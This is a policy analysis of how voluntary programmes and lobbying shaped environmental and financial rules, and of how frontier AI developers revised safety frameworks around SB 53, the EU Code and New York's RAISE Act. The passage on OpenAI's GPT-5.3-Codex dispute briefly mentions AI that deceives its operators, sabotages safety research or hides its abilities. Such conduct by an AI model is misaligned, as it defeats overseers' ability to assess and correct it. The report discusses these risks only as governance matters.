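Early joiners were under more political pressure. Their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws, and the utilities themselves spent more on proceedings before regulators. They were also larger and more likely to belong to the main trade association. Late joiners faced no more political pressure than utilities that stayed out. But nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed one utility among the nation's worst polluters partly because it had not joined, so signing had become an easy way to avoid embarrassment.

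A late joiner could also assume its effort would not matter. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that the commitments already amounted to nearly half the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992. Early joiners had reason to tolerate companies that did little, because a long list of participants helped them argue against a law.

The 14.1% figure is less reliable than the contrast suggests. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used traits such as size and visibility to predict which utilities would join early, then used those predictions to explain emissions. If large, prominent utilities would have become cleaner anyway, the estimated effect of joining early would include that improvement. With only 21 late joiners, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement among them.

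### Canada's ARET programme

Canada gave industry a larger role from the start in its Accelerated Reduction/Elimination of Toxics (ARET) programme, which began in 1994 and which companies helped negotiate and sponsor. Antweiler and Harrison (2007), in *Canada's voluntary ARET program*, explain that the organisers expected this early involvement to make companies more committed. According to the government's *Program Summary*, the goals for 2000 were to cut companies' emissions of toxic substances that persist and build up in living things by 90%, and of other listed toxic substances by 50%.

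Antweiler and Harrison checked ARET's self-reported success and found that the programme sped up reductions in five cases, slowed them in two and made no discernible difference in ten. Industry sponsorship seems to have backfired by leading to features, such as confidential data, that damaged the programme's credibility.

The threat of regulation was also weak. In testimony to the Canadian parliament, published on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on a 1999 government audit said that regulation was out of favour at the time and considered expensive. The witness thought ARET had probably produced some reductions but also had substantial problems. ARET is therefore better evidence of what companies do when they help design a programme and expect few consequences if it fails, and a poor test of what they do when they expect a law.

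### Voluntary pressure compared with law

Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed research on mandatory and voluntary pressures in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies*. They concluded that mandatory regulation typically has a strong, positive influence on companies' environmental performance, while voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to significantly improve it. *Do Climate Change Regulatory Pressures Increase Corporate Environmental Sustainability Performance?* (2024) describes a similar consensus that companies respond more to regulators than to other groups.

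This is good reason to doubt that a voluntary programme can replace a law. But where no law has enough votes to pass, the alternative to a voluntary programme may be nothing. An improvement of a few per cent is then worth having, as long as the programme does not make a later law less likely. That condition matters because many utilities joined the Climate Challenge to make a law less likely.

The reviewers' conclusion is also about averages, and programmes differ. Researchers have recently turned to asking which ones work. In *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes to examine whether results depend on how rigorous a programme's internal rules are.

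### Why some companies followed through

Most of the better results come from programmes with outside monitoring. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied companies in China that were certified to international management standards. Although the companies had passed the same kind of certification, they chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked and what penalties the companies expected.

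A public inventory can help with this checking. Kathryn Harrison argues that compulsory reporting of releases supported both 33/50 and ARET because it let the public pressure polluters and let outsiders compare companies' claims with the record. But the chemical makers in Responsible Care also reported to such an inventory and improved no faster than competitors outside the programme, so publishing information is not enough unless someone acts on it.

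After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessments to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite research crediting the institute with a large reduction in the risk of accidents, but caution that the industry also had fewer companies and less competition. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes combine clear and impartial evaluation with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

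Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

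Short and Toffel inferred that self-regulation draws on an organisation's own sense of obligation, and that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their result can be consistent with the case studies in which a threat brought an industry to an agreement, if a threat mainly brings in reluctant companies. Suppose that without a threat 20 companies make a promise and 80% keep it, while with a threat 60 make it and 40% keep it. The rate of follow-through halves, but kept promises rise from 16 to 24. A review of voluntary programmes in Resources (2007) found that rewards similarly drew in more participants but did little to increase the improvement per participant.

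If a threat of regulation ends when companies sign, many will therefore probably sign without following through. Early joiners of the Climate Challenge still faced their state regulators after joining, and participants in 33/50 could still expect inspections. The European carmakers, too, improved fastest after the Commission had announced binding limits. The fines under SB 53 put some lasting pressure on AI developers, but there is no public inventory yet that measures how risky their models are, so an outsider would struggle to repeat King and Lenox's comparison.

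## Studies of lobbying before environmental and financial rules were settled

Companies can influence a law indirectly by joining a voluntary programme. They can also hire lobbyists, meet officials, or send written objections, either themselves or through a trade association. Researchers have studied these lobbying efforts closely in American climate policy, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and bank regulation.

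### Four aims of lobbying

A company that lobbies on an announced rule may want to stop it, weaken it, delay it, or obtain a version that burdens its rivals more. All four aims appear in the debate over the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that contained the Volcker Rule. The act left hundreds of decisions to regulators, who must publish each proposed rule and consider written comments before finalising it. The examples below come from Libgober (2020), *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, a study of the letters that publicly traded companies sent to the Federal Reserve Board.

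| Aim | Example | How to detect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the rule | PlainsCapital Bank asked the Board to abandon a proposal entirely | Requests to withdraw a rule; spending against a bill | Rules and bills fail for many reasons |
| Weaken it | Goldman Sachs asked for a new exclusion for credit funds | Changes between the proposed and final text that match a request | Officials may have planned the change anyway |
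| Delay it | Wells Fargo asked for the full 12 months to comply | Requests for later dates; dates that slip | Some companies need the time |
| Burden rivals | Visa and Mastercard wanted a debit card rule to cover American Express and PayPal | Requests about competitors; support for a rule from a company it would bind | The company may only want equal treatment |

Delay is the hardest of these to interpret. A bank that asks for another year may need to rebuild its computer systems, but Libgober points out that it can also keep earning money from a practice the rule will ban, and that a friendlier Congress may be elected in the meantime. Dodd-Frank required regulators to propose a rule on executive pay within nine months. They did so, then withdrew the proposal, and almost a decade after the act they had still not adopted a rule.

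Official lobbying records omit much of this activity. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, comment letters and many other contacts with agencies do not count as lobbying, and LSE (2024) describes how large financial institutions and leading law firms routinely rely on these exemptions. A researcher who looks only at declared spending could wrongly conclude that companies lose interest once Congress passes a law, when they have moved on to the agency that writes the detailed rules.

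### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

Declared spending is more useful for studying a bill that is still in Congress. The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in the summer of 2009, but it failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

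To find out what those companies had at stake, a researcher could ask them, but a company that opposes a bill has every reason to exaggerate its cost. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, inferred the stakes from share prices instead. The idea is that a share price already reflects the chance that investors give a law, so it moves when that chance does. Suppose that news raises the chance of a law from 40% to 50%, and a company's shares fall by 1% relative to the rest of the market. Then

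effect of the law on the company's value = −1% ÷ 0.10 = −10%

The chance that a bill will pass can be estimated from a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. Meng and Rode combined their estimates with federal lobbying records and found that a company's lobbying spending was significantly related to how much the bill would change the company's value, according to DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019).

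Companies that stood to lose lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain. For both sides, each extra dollar had less effect as spending rose. Meng and Rode used these results in a game-theoretic model to calculate that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points (from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*). They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which, divided by 0.13, implies that they valued the bill at about $460 billion.

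Even if these figures are right, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other common explanations for its defeat, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill in a Senate without lobbyists, so the 13 points depend on the model. The finding that opponents lobbied more effectively is better supported because it comes from comparing many companies.

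Meng and Rode suggest that lawmakers give more free permits to the companies most likely to oppose a bill. This concession would not raise total emissions, because the cap stays the same whoever receives the permits. An AI safety law has no permits to give away, so its sponsors would have to win over opponents with something like an exemption or a later start date, and either would reduce what the law achieves.

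### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1975 to 1986 it led the industry's opposition to further controls, set up an industry group for the purpose and publicly denied that the science justified cuts. Smith (1998) describes how DuPont then changed sides. Between 1986 and 1988, as governments negotiated and ratified the Montreal Protocol, it lobbied them to reach a binding agreement quickly and make it stronger.

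Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute DuPont's change of position largely to self-interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international rule offered DuPont and a few other producers a new market in more profitable chemicals. Customers had little reason to pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. Maxwell and Briscoe also argue that the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of an American law mattered. DuPont could not count on avoiding regulation, so it was choosing between kinds of regulation.

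Greenpeace's account, *Du Pont*, disputes that the company came to support regulation. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", and Greenpeace accuses it of campaigning against effective controls even after governments had signed the protocol. Greenpeace campaigned against the company, but its evidence is partly compatible with the other accounts. DuPont could sincerely have wanted a treaty while opposing a law in the United States alone, because the law would have bound DuPont but not its foreign competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them too.

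The treaty it supported was also limited. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and gives more credit to the changes governments made to it between 1988 and 1995. A company's support for a moderate first rule is therefore weak evidence that it would support one strong enough to solve the problem.

Greenpeace also reports that DuPont suspended its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, because it no longer expected pressure to act. If so, the threat of regulation had led DuPont to prepare early.

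### Meetings and comments on Dodd-Frank

After Dodd-Frank passed, lobbying shifted to the agencies writing the rules. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024) estimates that organised interests spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers and lobbyists to alter the proposed rules. Libgober studied whether such lobbying benefited those who did it, using logs of staff meetings with outsiders that the Federal Reserve Board began publishing after the financial crisis. Libgober collected 904 of these logs and 7,709 comments, then tracked share prices minute by minute around the announcement of 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones.

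When the Board announced a proposal, shares in companies that had met its staff beforehand rose by about half a standard deviation more than usual for such a short period. Shares in their most similar competitors that had not met the staff rose by a quarter to a third. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had met the staff. Written comments seemed to bring a smaller private advantage. After final rules, companies that had commented did no better than their closest competitors that had not.

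Shares rose even in companies that took no part in the meetings, which suggests that investors had feared stricter proposals. This makes it harder to interpret the comparison between companies that had meetings and those that did not. A company with more at stake in a rule has more reason to ask for a meeting, and its shares will also rise further if the rule turns out mild, whether or not the meeting changed anything. Libgober matched companies on size, political spending, number of senior lawyers and analyst coverage, but two banks alike in all these ways can still differ in how much a particular rule would cost them. Libgober is also cautious about what caused the difference in share gains.

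In a separate check, Libgober compared the first three requests in each of 215 comments from public companies with the text of the final rule. Regulators made at least a partial concession to about three quarters of the comments, but granted all three requests in full for only 5%. In the hour after the announcement, shares in companies that won a concession did better than shares in companies that won none.

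Libgober attributes the greater value of meetings to the fact that officials have the most freedom before they publish a proposal. The debit card rule is an example. Congress told the Board to ensure that the fees banks earned from debit card payments were reasonable, which left several possible approaches. The staff chose a price cap of 12 cents per transaction. At the public meeting on the proposal, Governor Kevin Warsh asked why the staff had put the Board "in the price-setting business", and several other governors were also uneasy. The proposal then drew 11,000 comments, hearings in Congress and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate. The Board kept the cap but raised it to about 21 cents.

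Studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also found that meetings mattered. In *Presence and influence in lobbying*, Ban and You (2019) identified more than 2,900 organisations that lobbied on Dodd-Frank in Congress, at the SEC or both, and checked which ones the SEC cited in its final rules. Organisations that had met the SEC or hired its former employees were much more likely to be cited. The SEC also cited comments from trade associations and members of Congress more than those from other groups. Citations are a loose measure of influence, because an agency may cite a comment to reject it.

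CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes a more direct measure that compares the views of companies, experts and small investors with the rules. Companies that met the SEC were about 7.2 percentage points more likely to have their views reflected in a proposed rule. Commenting through an association raised that likelihood by about 5 percentage points for proposed rules and 2.5 for adopted ones.

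If the same pattern holds for AI, lobbying on the FRONTIER Act would be most valuable in the months after it passes but before the new official publishes draft rules. Outsiders would see little of that lobbying unless the Commerce Department kept public logs like the Board's.

### Whether banks captured the Basel Committee

Influence is harder to measure in an international body, where regulators from many countries also bargain with one another. Between 1998 and 2004 the Basel Committee negotiated Basel II, the bank capital standards that preceded those it adopted after the financial crisis. Many scholars later blamed Basel II's weaknesses on regulatory capture, meaning that the banks had gained control of the regulators.

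Lall argues that large international banks used their personal links with the committee to reach the decision-makers first and shape the rules at the expense of smaller banks and financial stability. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, reconstructs the same negotiations from archives and interviews. Young agrees that the banks had unprecedented access but finds that it did not always give them influence, and that when it did, the rules sometimes became stricter.

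Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. It found that conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was enough for success, and the combination that worked was fragile.

Goldbach counted how many of each participant's positions ended up in the agreement.

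| Participant | Positions adopted | Positions rejected | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| US regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| International banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

These figures seem to favour Young, since a captured committee would be unlikely to reject most of what the banks wanted. But the count gives a minor definition the same weight as a rule worth billions. It would also understate the early influence that Lall describes, because if a committee absorbed a bank's ideas before drafting, those ideas would look like the committee's own. In Goldbach's analysis, national coalitions of politicians and companies competed with international coalitions of companies and regulators, so the contest was not simply between banks and regulators.

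*Bank Lobbying*, a review for the International Monetary Fund by Igan and Lambert (2019), concluded that the overall evidence on bank lobbying is consistent with regulatory capture, which weakens support for strict rules and allows riskier practices. Young's work gives good reason to doubt that capture occurs every time banks gain access. It also suggests that regulators have more room to act when companies disagree.

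### What regulators learn from lobbying

The usual defence of lobbying is that companies have information regulators need. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, could hardly judge whether debit card fees were reasonable without knowing what a payment cost. In August 2010, the month after Dodd-Frank became law, Visa brought the Board's staff a study of the costs of banks' debit card programmes.

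The Board also surveyed 131 banks. Its first cap, 12 cents, was the median cost in that survey, so half the surveyed banks could cover their costs. Its final cap was about the 80th percentile, which raised that share to about four fifths. Because both caps came from the Board's own survey, the banks' campaign seems to have made the Board more generous without correcting its view of the costs.

Some of what officials learn is political. Libgober notes that "credible" information can mean evidence about a rule's effects or a sign of how hard a company will fight. An agency that softens a rule after learning how hard a company will fight has learned nothing from that about whether the rule is good.

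*Comments that Count* (2026) looks at letters that public companies sent to the SEC about rules on corporate governance, such as those that affect shareholders' power over managers. If companies write to share useful expertise, their shareholders should benefit when the SEC takes the advice. Most letters favoured managers, and they often came from companies with weaker governance. When the SEC cited such a letter and changed the rule in managers' favour, the paper found that the company's shares fell on the release of the final rule, which suggests that the letters served managers better than shareholders.

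This test works because managers and shareholders have conflicting interests in governance rules. It would be less informative for an AI safety rule, because a bad one could mostly harm people who own no shares in the developer.

Young found that banks sometimes made Basel II stricter. This fits the defence better, since regulators may have learned of a risk they had missed, but the banks may also have wanted stricter rules for their competitors. A government can depend less on either kind of advice by collecting its own data, as the Board did, though measuring the dangers of an AI model is much harder than asking a bank for its costs.

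### How voluntary action affects support for a law

Companies can also try to influence the people who ask for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government regulation.

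These experiments directly support the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies do just enough to keep citizens from organising. The result for activists and officials matters most, because most voters would never have organised anyway. Selection cannot explain the result, because these were experiments.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This limits how far AI developers can forestall regulation, because one prominent developer that refuses to sign could undo much of the political benefit for the rest.

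Other experiments have found that news of companies changing their practices can instead increase public support for a law requiring the change, depending on a person's political views. The news may draw attention to the problem and show that solving it is affordable. In a real campaign, opponents would also point out how modest a voluntary programme was, and an accident could quickly make it look inadequate. The experiments are therefore better evidence that voluntary action can forestall regulation than of how long the effect lasts.

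Even temporary relief from regulation can be valuable to a company. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together, concludes that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

### Whether lobbying replaces early compliance

Lobbying and early compliance are substitutes if doing more of one gives a company less reason to do the other, and complements if it gives more reason. Either is plausible, because a company that expects to defeat a rule would waste money preparing for it, while one that has already prepared would gain from a rule its rivals aren't ready for.

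Few studies observe both lobbying and preparation in the same companies. *Comments that Count* comes close, because a company's existing governance is a rough measure of how ready it is for stricter governance rules. The companies with weaker governance lobbied for rules that favoured managers, so they appear to have lobbied instead of preparing.

Two studies of banks suggest, by contrast, that the same kind of bank both lobbied more and did more to comply early. *Banks' Lobbying Determinants* found that after the Dodd-Frank bill was announced, lobbying rose significantly among banks that earned more from trading and from securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale to investors. Keppo and Korte found that the banks most affected by the Volcker Rule shrank their trading books early. Neither study links lobbying to compliance in individual banks. The early joiners of the Climate Challenge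 also combined higher spending on regulatory proceedings with lower emissions.

A company may lobby more and prepare more because it has more at stake. Suppose a large trading bank spends $10 million on lobbying and $10 million on preparation, while a small one spends $1 million on each. Both kinds of spending are higher at the large bank, even if every extra million it spends on lobbying replaces a million of preparation. A better test would need an event that made lobbying easier without changing the cost of the rule, such as a company's home-state senator becoming chair of the committee in charge. If the company then slowed its preparations, lobbying would be a substitute for preparation.

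Without such a test, the purpose of a company's lobbying is probably the best guide to whether it is also preparing to comply. A company that lobbies to stop a rule is likely to do so instead of preparing, because success would make preparation unnecessary. A company that lobbies for a later date also has less reason to comply early, although it may still comply in the end. A company that wants a rule to burden its rivals has to prepare for it. DuPont, for example, needed other chemicals to sell before it could profit from a limit on CFCs. A company that wants to weaken a rule may prepare for the parts it expects to survive while it fights the rest. What an AI developer asks lawmakers for should therefore be a better sign of whether it is preparing than how much it spends on lobbying.

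## The record of AI developers before each legal deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each rewritten their safety policies several times. All three date their revisions, so readers can compare the changes with the legal deadlines. In the table, Anthropic's version dates come from the changelog of its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's come from the version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

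| Date | Developer | Document | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | 4 days before the Seoul AI summit |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | 16 days after the SB 1047 veto |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 15 days after President Trump rescinded the Biden order on AI |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 12 weeks after the same event |
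| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | 11 weeks before the EU duties began |
| 22 September 2025 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 7 weeks after the EU duties began; 1 week before Newsom signed SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 13 days before SB 53 applied |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 8 weeks after SB 53 applied |
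| 17 April 2026 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 15 weeks before EU enforcement powers began |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 9 weeks before EU enforcement powers began |

Developers made so many revisions in these two years, and there were so many political events, that almost any revision falls close to an event. A match between what a company changed and what a particular rule requires is therefore better evidence that regulation influenced the change than its date is. The company's stated reasons also help, although it may prefer to present a change as its own idea.

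### Signatures and refusals in Europe

The European Commission published the final Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. On 1 August, the day before the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total is a poor measure of commitment to safety, because the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

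xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed that chapter and nothing else. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. If safety work were the most expensive part of the Code, a company choosing among the chapters would probably have left that one out.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either. A company that has not signed can show that it complies by comparing its own measures with the Code's, but Kodama and Chen note that the Commission may then send it more requests for information. A company of Meta's size has the resources to answer these extra requests.

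Signing may also have required little change. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the drafters' requirements had some basis in industry practice. But most companies may still have had no matching passage for a given measure, and a written policy does not prove that a company follows it. Stelling and colleagues did not present their comparison as a finding about legal compliance.

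The best-known cases of AI products being delayed or withheld in Europe concern privacy. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The immediate dispute was over training models on Europeans' public posts. Data protection law had applied since 2018, so neither case is much evidence of how developers respond to a rule before it takes effect.

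### What signatories changed before enforcement

In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The Code, which Google had signed the month before, covers this risk, but SB 53 does not. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced the change, credits Google's own research on manipulation and cites no law. The Code and the research may both have contributed, since a company can study a risk for years and then add it to its formal policy when it signs a code that requires this.

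In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The EU Code led the company to address the subject again thirteen months later, as harmful manipulation, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote for the Code and SB 53. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before release. The framework sets out three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation.

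Of the developers' security policies, Google's April 2026 revision most closely matches a rule. Earlier versions recommended Security Level 2, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for models with dangerous abilities. The new version recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and security teams on call around the clock. The Code also sets defence against these two threats as the minimum for every signatory.

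Google and OpenAI also both refer to "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", a phrase that appears in the Code's security appendix. Google again cites no law as its reason, but it almost certainly consulted the Code when writing version 3.1.

It is much less certain whether Google's security changed along with its policy. Google says its security may often exceed the recommended levels, so version 3.1 may describe teams it already had. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges that adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better.

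Google's stronger security level came eight months after the EU duties began, and OpenAI's new document came nine months after, so both were early only relative to the start of enforcement. The date of the first possible fine may matter more to companies than the date the duties begin. But OpenAI describes its published document as a summary of a fuller framework for the Code, and it may have finished that framework much earlier.

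### Anthropic's document for California

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework 81 days after Newsom signed SB 53 and 13 days before the law applied. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Other developers had already published safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These companies could try to meet the new duty with their existing frameworks, and Google seems to have done this. In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI notes, and tentatively welcomes, that Google has no separate compliance framework.

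Anthropic said that much of its new document grew out of practices it had followed for years. To show what was new, the table compares the document with the voluntary policy in force at the time and with the version that replaced that policy two months later. It draws on Anthropic's announcement, on Kodama and Chen for the statute, and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI.

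| Risk | Voluntary policy, May 2025 | Compliance framework, December 2025 | Voluntary policy, February 2026 | In SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, no formal category | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Sabotage and loss of control | No separate category | Yes | Sabotage added | Yes |
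| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Not in Anthropic's summary | Yes | No |

Anthropic's compliance framework raised cyberattacks and loss of control to full risk categories, and both are listed in the statute. The company had already been assessing its models' hacking abilities, so the law may have changed its promises more than its testing.

The law seems to have mattered more in the following months. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all mention of cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggested that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to lead to catastrophe. SB 53 still requires the company to cover them in its compliance framework, so the statute preserved a written commitment on these risks.

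In December Anthropic had argued for the law, writing that it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased. That argument holds only for commitments in the document that the law covers. Anthropic named its compliance framework as that document and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer with two documents can put its most ambitious promises in the one with no fine for breaking them, though it still faces some legal risk because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

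### OpenAI's first dispute under the law

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. For models in that category, the framework requires safeguards against an AI that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards and so breaking SB 53, the California law that makes the framework binding.

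OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

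Whoever is right about the wording, the dispute is evidence that OpenAI had not prepared thoroughly. OpenAI had 94 days between the signing of the law and the date it became binding, and another month before the release, to rewrite an unclear sentence that a careful legal department would have found. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the affair especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

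The separate compliance document followed on 28 May and is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the document explains how its practices align with new legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the new document is more loosely worded. It describes tiers of dangerous ability without attaching a particular safeguard to any of them, and commits the company to "appropriate" measures. This wording would make a complaint like the one in February much harder to bring.

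OpenAI has not linked the document to the dispute, and it needed a public summary for the EU Code anyway. Still, the document is close to what one would expect from a company that had learned that specific promises carry legal risk. It appeared after the binding date and after the company had faced an accusation, not during the notice period.

The document does contain some firm duties. OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. It will review the document yearly and publish changes promptly, as SB 53 requires. It will also decide every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for the EU. These are real administrative changes, though OpenAI itself decides which risks are acceptable.

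### Preparing for New York

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and developers have published little specific to it. In February, ten months before that date and a month before the state settled the final text, Anthropic (2026) listed the act among the laws that its public documents address. Those documents include the compliance framework it had written for California. OpenAI named California and the EU in its May document but not New York. Google's April framework cites none of these laws.

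Waiting to prepare for New York's RAISE Act may be sensible. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer that had written a document to comply with the December 2025 text would have had to revise it. The state's new oversight office can also issue its own rules, which gives companies another reason to wait. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the later enforcement date gives developers more time, and advises them to start by checking whether the act covers them.

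Developers' silence in early December is weak evidence that they are unprepared, because much of the remaining preparation would not be visible from outside. To meet New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, a company needs staff who can investigate quickly and lawyers who can decide which incidents must be reported, but it doesn't need to publish anything. Its framework for New York will be public, but may not appear until shortly before the law takes effect. Anthropic released its California framework less than two weeks before California's deadline.

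### When regulation became less likely

If the prospect of law makes developers more careful, they should become less careful when that prospect fades. Three events can test this, although the recent postponement in Europe is a poor test. It applied to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*, and did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so it gave frontier developers little reason to relax.

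Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is a more promising test. Sixteen days later, Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called "more flexible and nuanced" (announcement reproduced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). The new version retained the promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards and added new thresholds for upgrading them, but it widened an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that from the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

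Sixteen days is too short to draft a policy of that size, so the veto probably did not cause the revision. Anthropic may still have expected a veto while it was writing the revision.

In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Google released the next version of its safety framework two weeks later and included an exploratory approach to models that reason deceptively, so it was not simply cutting back. OpenAI's April revision of its own framework was looser in some respects. It dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks and reserved the right to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

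Anthropic made a small change to its next security standard in May 2025, shortly before applying it for the first time. Version 2.2 of the company's own policy removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. That policy also set the deadline, and Anthropic met it partly by changing the requirement.

A law that bound every developer would make the exceptions for rivals' behaviour largely unnecessary, even though they are not directly about law. A company that stops expecting such a law therefore has more reason to want an exception.

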